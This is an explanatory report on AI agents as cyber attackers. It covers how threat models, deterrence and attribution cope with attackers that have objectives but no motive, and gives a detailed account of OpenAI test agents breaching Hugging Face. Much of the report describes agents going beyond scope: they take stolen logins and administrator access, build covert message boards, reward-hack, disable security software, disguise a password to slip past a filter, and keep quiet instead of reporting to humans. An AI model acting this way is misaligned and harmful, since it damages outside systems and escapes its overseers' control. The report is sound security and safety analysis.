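# Goal-directed AI attackers and the limits of motive, deterrence and attribution in threat models

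## What threat models assume about attackers

A threat model is a structured account of what could attack a system, how, and with what result. Organisations use one to decide what to defend, because they cannot defend everything equally well. For example, a bank that expects thieves spends its security budget on the payment system, while a newspaper that expects a hostile government spends its budget on hiding its sources. Both plans depend on guesses about what people want, what they can do and what would deter them. AI agents, which are AI models that can act over many steps by running code or using a network, can now break into computer systems too. It is unclear how many of these guesses still hold when the attacker is software working towards a result.

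### Capability, intent and opportunity

Security analysts commonly define a threat as a combination of intent, capability and opportunity. *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, an introduction to the study of attackers, uses this definition and warns that a threat to one organisation may be no threat to another. Intent is the will to do harm and the aim behind it. Capability covers skill, tools and money. Opportunity is a way in, such as an unpatched server or a careless supplier. A column in SecurityWeek points out that defenders create much of the opportunity themselves by running vulnerable systems, so they can also remove it. Intent and capability belong to the attacker, and defenders can mostly only estimate them.

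A threat model usefully narrows the list of possible attackers by counting only those who have capability, opportunity and intent. A locksmith walking past a house is capable of breaking in and may well have the opportunity, but nobody includes locksmiths in a threat model because they lack the intent. Most companies' threat models leave out most of the world's skilled programmers for the same reason.

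Cyber Prep, a scheme from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines an attacker's intent to include both the outcomes it seeks and the consequences it wants to avoid. The scheme also pairs types of attacker with typical aims. The lowest level covers casual hackers who want to embarrass someone, and the next covers activists, insiders, spammers and industrial spies who act for profit or a cause.

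### How NIST rates attackers and accidents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned a version of this rule into a procedure in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Rev. 1, September 2012). The guide covers most federal information systems, and NIST encourages states and private companies to use it too.

It defines a threat broadly, as "any circumstance or event" that could do harm through an information system. The assessor sorts the sources of threat into four types. Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers. Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are equipment and software that fail, and environmental sources are disasters and outages beyond the organisation's control.

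This sorting determines what the assessor rates next. For an adversary, the assessor rates capability, intent and targeting, each on a scale from very low to very high. Targeting means how precisely and persistently the adversary goes after this particular organisation. For the other types, such as a burst pipe, the assessor rates only the range of effects, meaning how much of the organisation's computing the mishap would affect.

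NIST tells assessors to estimate the likelihood of accidents and failures from historical evidence, empirical data or other factors. For adversaries, they typically base the estimate on intent, capability and targeting. The methods differ because a company can look up how often disks fail, but has no comparable table for the odds that a foreign intelligence service will target it next year. Assessors have to rely instead on a judgement about what the service wants.

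The intent scale combines how much damage the adversary seeks with how much it cares about avoiding detection. At the lowest level, the adversary wants to disrupt or deface the organisation's systems and does not care about detection. At "high", it wants to undermine critical parts of the organisation's work, or to put itself in a position to do so later, and cares a great deal about avoiding detection. At "very high", it wants to cripple or destroy a core function, and cares about detection only to the extent that it would interfere with that goal.

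Adversaries also react to defences, which NIST calls threat shifting. An attacker who meets a strong safeguard may wait, pick an easier target, add resources or change methods. Floods don't react to defences, so a flood barrier stays about as effective as when it was built.

### One company, three attackers

For a hypothetical 400-person company that builds control units for power grids, an assessor might rate three possible attackers on NIST's scales like this.

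| Attacker | What the attacker wants | Capability | Intent | Targeting | What the company protects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gang, which locks files and sells the key | Money, from anyone who will pay | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Backups and internet-facing servers |
| Foreign intelligence service | A hidden way into the customers' power grids | Very high | High | Very high | The system that signs software updates |
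| Engineer passed over for promotion | Revenge | Low | Very high | High | Deletion rights and the accounts of departing staff |

The ratings are debatable, but they follow NIST's wording fairly closely. The gang gets "low" for targeting because it looks for easy victims within a class of valuable organisations and would be equally satisfied with another firm in that class. The engineer has few resources but gets the top rating for intent because the engineer's aim is to wreck the company's main product.

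The company has the same network and the same weaknesses in every row, but the order of work differs and depends almost entirely on the second column. Good offline backups solve a large part of the problem if the gang is the main worry. They do very little against the intelligence service, because it wants the company to keep shipping updates as usual. NIST makes the same point more generally, saying that knowing an attacker's intent and targeting lets an organisation narrow down the events it has to consider.

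### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Motive also gives the defender a way to influence attackers before an attack begins. The engineer has a salary and a clean record to lose, and the intelligence service would rather keep its methods secret. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an act by making them believe they will lose more than they expect to gain.

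The vocabulary comes from Cold War strategy. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, set out to join two ideas that earlier writing on strategy had kept apart. Deterrence works on an enemy's "intentions", in the words that Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes from Snyder, while defence reduces the enemy's "capability" to do damage. Deterrence itself comes in two forms:

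- Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to impose a cost afterwards. In computer security the cost might be prosecution, sanctions, dismissal or a counter-attack.
- Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed or too expensive to try. Backups that make a ransom pointless are an example, as are login keys that an attacker cannot steal remotely.

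Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial tend to threaten an attacker with different harms, though Snyder did not think the line between them was perfectly sharp. In Yamashita's account, punishment threatens a large harm that may well never arrive, while denial threatens a smaller one that almost certainly will. The account also includes a formula that weighs the chance and size of the harm against the gain.

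Denial can stop an attack even when it fails to deter the attacker. A strong lock deters only burglars who know about it, but it also keeps out those who don't. A threat of punishment that fails to deter has achieved nothing, because carrying it out does not undo the attack. Schelling makes this point about nuclear war in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he argues that devastating the Soviet Union in retaliation would not stop the Soviet attack that provoked it.

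The threat of punishment deters attackers only if they perceive it, understand which behaviour will trigger it, and value what is threatened. In Schelling's account, force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but hurting requires a victim "that can feel pain or has something to lose". The pain must also be avoidable, because someone who expects to suffer whatever they do has no reason to comply. Schelling gives the example of a driver trying to bully another car out of the way at a junction. This works only if the other driver sees the danger, cares about the car and can control it, and Schelling adds that it will not work against an unmanned vehicle.

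The remaining condition is that the attacker expects the victim to find out who did it. Lin explains in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that a victim who cannot tell who was responsible cannot punish them, which makes it difficult to deter the next attack. But the attacker does not have to be certain of being identified. Nye argues that attackers never know quite how good the other side's investigators are, and that this doubt is often enough to deter them.

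### Three levels of attribution

Attribution means identifying the machines, the system and the person or organisation behind an attack. Lin separates three answers to the question "who did it?" and uses an invented case to show how much they can differ.

An intruder takes over a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas belonging to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, had broken into her computer from one in Greece. The head of the group, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, Ivan had mentioned to Sergey over dinner that activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was causing him problems, but they did not discuss hacking.

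Attribution at the level of the machine points to Karen's computer and then to the one in Greece, and at the level of the person it points to George. The third level is the sponsor, or in Lin's terms the party "ultimately responsible", which might be Sergey, Ivan or the Russian state. Choosing among them is partly a legal and political decision that forensic work cannot settle.

Whom or what an investigator needs to identify depends on the purpose. Blocking the traffic requires identifying only the machine, while an arrest requires identifying a person, and sanctions against a government require identifying the attack's sponsor. Mistakes become more likely as the investigator moves from machine to person to sponsor. After thieves took 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, as Nye recounts. By 2015 the US Justice Department had instead identified a criminal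 gang led by two Israelis and an American.

Attribution in this sense also presupposes that someone meant harm. Lin notes that it does not usually cover errant behaviour from causes other than foul play. Investigators first decide whether an incident was an accident or a malicious act, and they look for a culprit only if it was malicious.

### Attackers with an objective and no motive

Motive here means what a person wants from an attack, such as money, secrets, revenge or political effect. An AI agent instead has an objective, the result it is working towards, which may come from an instruction, a score or its training. The difference matters for security because an agent can do damage while pursuing a harmless objective. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine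 bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system. The service went down for 13 hours, though nobody involved had a motive for taking it down.

That was an outage and not a break-in, but the same gap can open up in an attack. It helps to sort attacks by how much of the work a person decides:

- In a directed attack, a person chooses the target and the main steps and uses AI as a tool, for instance to write a convincing email to a bank's staff.
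- In a delegated attack, a person sets a hostile aim, such as extorting money from hospitals, and AI agents choose most of the steps.
- In an unintended attack, an AI agent attacks although no person ordered or wanted it, as happened in July 2026 when agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an episode that Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, covers.

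A directed attack fits the older threat models fairly well because the person's motive explains both the target and the method. In a delegated attack, the motive still explains why an attack happened, but perhaps not why it hit a particular hospital or took a particular route. An unintended attack is hard to assess using SP 800-30. The agent may look for a way around a barrier, as NIST says adversaries do, but there is no ill will to rate on the intent scale. The guide's scale for accidental threats covers only the range of effects, so an assessor can't use it to record that the agent may try another route when blocked.

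In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory make a strong version of the claim that security planning built on motive fails when the attacker is an optimiser. An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever actions best serve its objective. They say traditional defence planning focuses on human adversaries, whether state or non-state, and overlooks powerful AI systems that direct themselves. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. A highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share those incentives, so sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect on it. They also raise a separate concern about attribution, that AI could make attacks very hard to trace.

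The claim covers three uses of motive in threat models: setting priorities, deterrence and attribution. If nobody wanted the attack, a defender cannot work out from anyone's motives which systems to protect first. The threat of punishment does not deter an attacker with nothing to lose. An investigator who traces the intrusion to its source may find the machine and the organisation that was running the agent, but no one who meant any harm. Generous and colleagues have in mind an extreme case, an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power, and they acknowledge that it may be unlikely in the near term. The claim also applies to ordinary agents doing ordinary work for a company that would be horrified to learn what they had broken into.

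## How much of an AI-run attack people still direct

In most of the AI-run attacks that investigators have described since 2025, a person wanted the attack and picked the target. A small share, including the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, were unintended. Attacks that people delegate to AI became much more common in the autumn of 2026, and defenders planning for them need to know which decisions people still make.

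### How common each kind of attack is

Nobody has a reliable count of incidents involving AI attack tools. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported "numerous incidents" but gave no figure. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers lack an empirical basis for assessing the threat.

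The best available numbers come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used AI to develop capabilities, which mostly meant writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

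Someone who gets malware from a model and then decides where to use it is carrying out a directed attack. The figures therefore suggest that directed attacks were the norm that year, but they are a rough guide because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify. In 80% of the accounts, the misuse involved Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands itself, so some account holders may have delegated more than the categories show.

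Guru and colleagues scored each account on how dangerous the person was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the researchers also saw more people of low or moderate skill using models in live operations.

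Most known unintended attacks happened during tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed logins. Other cases may have gone unnoticed, because people study the results of a security test more closely than an office agent's routine work.

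### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented delegated attack is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful.

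The operators built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and passed them to several instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators wanted secrets, but they told Claude that they worked for security firms and gave it the objective of testing defences.

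The agents mapped the networks, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, they collected logins, searched databases and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and pace of activity, which peaked at several operations per second.

People supplied the other 10–20% of the effort. They chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in. They also authorised the use of stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and made the final decision about what data to take. Anthropic gives timings for two typical sequences:

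| Task | Work by AI agents | Work by people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to break in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

The 80–90% figure measures labour, but is easily misread as a share of control. Someone who spends five minutes approving a theft does little of the work but still decides that the theft will go ahead.

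The people also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as reporting logins that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Two criminal cases

Criminals soon worked in a similar way, often with less supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the cyber cases, people generally set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how the average criminal uses AI.

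One group of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One operator ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for logins that developers had left in the code. The operator used logins from this system and from a similar search of GitHub, a code-sharing site, to get into most of the known victims' systems. The operator chose where to search, but developers' carelessness largely determined who the victims were.

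Another affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In cases like these, the operator typically gives the agents a general goal, such as using a particular login. The agents examine the victim's systems, write and run scripts, and keep going until they finish the task. Anthropic adds that the operator often doesn't understand those systems.

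The second case is GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. After stealing about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, the criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then turned to AI companies, planting malicious instructions in one AI vendor's automated testing system that made it hand over the keys it held, including keys that give paid access to AI models. The criminal then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

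The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. For each target, a person kept a file that set the scope of the attack. Within that scope, some agents probed live websites and exploited weaknesses without supervision.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

By the autumn, attackers no longer had to build such a framework themselves. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on defending against attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are packages originally designed for authorised security testing. The operator sets a goal, and the software breaks it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and chooses the next step.

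*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the officials had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the frameworks are faster and cheaper than people working without such tools, and search more exhaustively. The frameworks are also noisy, which for now makes them easy to detect.

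Johnson also reports that some operators give AI agents little direction. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine or how to scout them. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it inject commands into a database.

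The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, saying that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the bureau named no culprits and announced no arrests. The warning is therefore weak evidence about who the operators are or how closely they supervise their agents. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far.

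Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, a free testing tool released in July that attackers adopted within weeks. Two campaigns linked to China show what it lets a group attempt:

- Microsoft found that the agents of a group it calls Storm-0940 tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several attacks, the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours.
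- CrowdStrike tied the tool to a campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The attackers got far enough to plant malware at nine of them.

Foreign ministries are traditional targets for spies, so the choice of victims does not suggest a new aim. This is consistent with what Britain's NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

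### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept all of these incidents and still doubt that autonomous attacks have changed much, but can no longer cite the lack of a visible surge, which was a good reason for doubt until recently. Software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer of 2026, but by 22 September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. That was still true on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the British agency reported a rise that had begun in September. The delay suggests that a quiet month in the statistics is not very reassuring.

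The unreliability of AI agents has quickly become a weaker limit on the size of attacks. In GTG-1002, agents invented results, so a person had to check them, and that person's time plausibly limited the size of the campaign. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite curl, a widely used piece of free software, as evidence of the change. In 2025 fabricated AI-written reports plagued programmes that pay people to report security flaws. By 2026 curl was receiving more reports of genuine flaws than before AI, even though many reports still came from AI. The UK's AI Security Institute found in April 2026 that two models could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, although only against small, weakly defended networks.

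The claim that AI has brought no new methods has held up better. The British officials said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. CISA likewise found no change in techniques or in the vulnerabilities attackers target. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the British agency had seen. Even so, the risk can rise without new methods. A forgotten key on an obscure server used to be fairly safe because few people would spend a week looking for it, but an agent may now find it in minutes.

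Sceptics are also right that "autonomous" is a misleading word for most of these attacks, given how much people still decide.

### Who makes each decision

An attack involves decisions about why to attack, whom to attack, how to do it and when to stop. In the three best-described cases, people and agents divided them like this:

| Decision | GTG-1002 | ShinyHunters affiliates | GTG-50020 |
|---|---|---|---|
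| Why | People wanted intelligence for a state | People wanted money | A person wanted money, then an unreleased AI model |
| Whom | People entered the targets | People chose where to look, and stolen logins largely determined the victims | A person set the scope for each target |
| How | Agents, with human approval at key points | Agents, given a general goal | Agents, some of them unsupervised |
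| When to stop | People decided what data to take | Agents often continued until they had finished the task | The workflow moved on to the next target |

In every column, a person supplied the reason for the attack. It is less clear that people always choose the victims. In another case Anthropic describes, a Chinese-speaking espionage group ran continuous scans for exposed systems, and the software used each round of findings to add targets for the next. The operators decided what sort of organisation to pursue.

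Attackers have delegated tactics to AI more than any other part of an attack. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If they were, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until it went undetected. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. If a new version of the malware appears two hours after a defender blocks the last one, the operator may simply have left the process running, though the defender might take it as a sign of a determined enemy.

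Defenders can therefore still use the motive in a delegated attack to judge roughly who else is at risk. A company that makes drone parts for Ukraine has good reason to worry about the Russian group, however its agents get in. Defenders could once also use an attack's methods and pace to infer the attackers' skill, their numbers and how much they cared about one victim. These clues are now much weaker, and Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist using stolen access to Claude broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular publishing system, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform.

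## How a task becomes an attack that no one ordered

On 13 May 2026, an AI agent in a training run at OpenAI needed a protein database file to finish its task. The file was missing, and the agent couldn't find it on the public internet. It then reasoned that the task might have come from Hugging Face, another company's website, and looked for the file there using a Hugging Face user's login token that was already exposed online. Nobody had asked the agent to do any hacking. OpenAI describes the episode in its technical report on the much larger break-in at Hugging Face two months later.

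Attacks that nobody ordered tend to develop from a blocked task. A person assigns the task, but something blocks the intended route, such as a missing file, a refused login or a puzzle with no solution. Instead of stopping, the agent looks for another route. Many of the alternatives require access it doesn't have, so it starts to collect passwords, permissions and network connections. At some point it finds that an outsider has something useful and tries to take it.

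An agent's early steps look like diligence. An employee who can't open a shared drive will also look for a copy elsewhere, and most managers would approve. But the employee would normally stop before using someone else's login. Whether an agent stops there depends on how its developer trained it and what its operator allows.

### Why access helps with almost any task

Researchers predicted this pursuit of access long before any AI system was capable of it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things. Researchers now call these instrumental goals because they are useful for achieving other goals. Money is an example for people, and the equivalents for software include computing power, data and access. An administrator's password is useful whether the task is to summarise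 sales figures, fix a bug or win a game. Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that without special precautions it would try to break into other machines and resist being switched off, even though its designers only wanted it to play chess.

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, argued in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that people leave much unsaid when they set a goal, because other people already know what they mean. An AI system may lack that background and satisfy the wording of the goal by breaking a rule that nobody thought to state. His example was Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI system told to maximise an engine's performance and pass the test might find the same trick by itself, and its owners might not notice.

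A system is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites an earlier case in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. That shortcut was harmless because it affected only the game, but an agent that can run code and use a network may find a shortcut that involves attacking someone else's computer.

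Training can turn such shortcuts into habits. In reinforcement learning, developers set a model many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI found that one agent, told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into where the original was kept and copied it. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a website that offered no way to set the time. It took full control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents earned a reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July intrusion.

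### From a spreadsheet to a message board

The first sign of trouble came on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. It referred to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried unsuccessfully to break into one of the few tools it could reach, an internal service that agents used to download software packages.

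Four days later, another agent was looking for the missing protein file. It guessed that another agent might have a copy, and left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but the notes now gave them a message board. By 26 May some of them had got out onto the internet, partly by using information from the board.

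OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not understand how the agents were using the board. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to agents in a hacking test that were using the package service to communicate and to move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. Agents had gained administrator access to the service on 26 June, and on 4 July they overloaded it and it stopped working. OpenAI closed the known gaps, rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

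### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular weakness. The agent must turn that weakness into a working attack and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct access to the internet.

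About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other things, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, without the filters that normally block hacking. These shares come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written to one another and to themselves.

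Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the output that any attack would need. The agent had noticed others using the package service, so it posted a request for ideas there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned work, asked each other to wait and vetoed one another's plans, with mixed results. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

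The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it, but the agents believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore kept looking for something that would help them pass, and came to think Hugging Face might have it. Accounts of exactly what they wanted there have changed.

On 9 July, agents broke into a test application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company, and began using it as a base. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and hundreds of other agents dropped their own projects to join in. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level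 control across several groups of servers.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They also took working passwords and keys for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system, along with some private data. Much of the data was about other hacking tests, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The agents altered one private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

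Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

The attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face cut it off. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. Meanwhile, other agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. An alert that day started the investigation that linked OpenAI to the intrusion on 20 July. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym,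 and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to tasks that its agents could not solve. For 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, none of its models had produced a correct answer before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

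Many of these tasks were probably unsolvable as set. METR cites an estimate that 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be attacked through the weakness the agent has to use. That is more than the share OpenAI's models had never solved, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. The test's makers had not meant to include unsolvable tasks, but it can be difficult to tell whether a flaw in a program is exploitable, and nobody had removed the programs whose flaws weren't.

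OpenAI also let some of the agents reason far more than its commercial products allow, because it wanted to know the most that its models could do. Agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. This finding overlaps with the one about unsolved tasks, since an agent with a solvable task can finish early, while one with an impossible task has reason to use its whole allowance. The agents rarely gave up in either case. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and has since begun expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

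The board then spread the problem from stuck agents to other agents. Instead of having to find a way onto the internet, a working login and a flaw in Hugging Face's systems alone, an agent could get all three from agents that had used the board earlier. OpenAI found that some agents had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased sharply over one training run. OpenAI thinks the habit developed from exercises in which it rewarded models for working together with an approved tool.

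Omohundro's prediction fits these events fairly well on access, but less well on survival. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for recruitment, and an AI classifier found that 66 of them had expressed a broad interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, often with no clear idea how these would help with their own task. Omohundro also expected advanced systems to protect themselves so that they could keep pursuing their goals, but agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail, because the results might help the others. Some of these agents had decided that their own task was already lost.

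### Agents that saw the limit and went on

The attack happened even though the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, and many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

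Of the 533 agents that were on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined. Some refused, including one that saw others running code on Hugging Face's servers and wrote that this was "clearly unethical. We won't." Others made odd choices about what to refuse. One agent had found access to an email account and asked the board whether it should send the owner of a private dataset a polite request for permission. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), though the email was arguably the mildest thing anyone had proposed.

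Messages from other agents could also lead an agent to reverse a refusal. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped short of running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no more authority than it did.

No agent is known to have told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases where an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one.

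The transcripts behind these findings were far too long for three people to read, so METR searched them with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR warns that these search agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make the behaviour look more reasonable than it was. The investigators checked many passages by hand, and the quoted reasoning is explicit enough that the main point does not depend on the search agents' summaries.

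### Office tasks and other tests

OpenAI's case involved an unusual model in a hacking test, so evidence from other organisations matters here. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, describes its experiments in *Emergent Cyber Behavior*. The company built a simulated corporate network and gave three office tasks to agents based on standard commercial models. The agents' instructions did not mention security or hacking.

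| Task | Obstacle | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Find a document on the company's internal wiki | The wiki refused access | Gave themselves administrator access and fetched the document |
| Download a file to a backup server | Security software blocked the file, which was malware | Found an administrator's password and switched the security software off |
| Draft a social media post from technical notes | A filter blocked the post because it contained a password | Disguised the password so that the filter missed it |

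This happened in what Irregular calls "a meaningful fraction of runs". The instructions did include encouragement that companies often give agents, such as telling them to find a way past errors. In the wiki experiment, a lead agent sent a second agent to fetch the document and refused to accept lack of access as a reason for failure. The second agent attacked the wiki under this pressure. Irregular suggests that models have absorbed so much writing about security that they treat a refusal as the start of an investigation, as a security researcher would.

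The experiment with the social media post is weaker evidence of an unintended attack than the wiki and backup cases, because it alone involved a malicious user, who had asked the agents to include the password. Irregular also mentions a coding agent that was blocked by a login barrier while trying to stop a web server in February 2026. It found another way to get full control of the machine and took it without asking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

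The most disturbing of the other cases involved real people. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated networks. The models had internet access and ran without their developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

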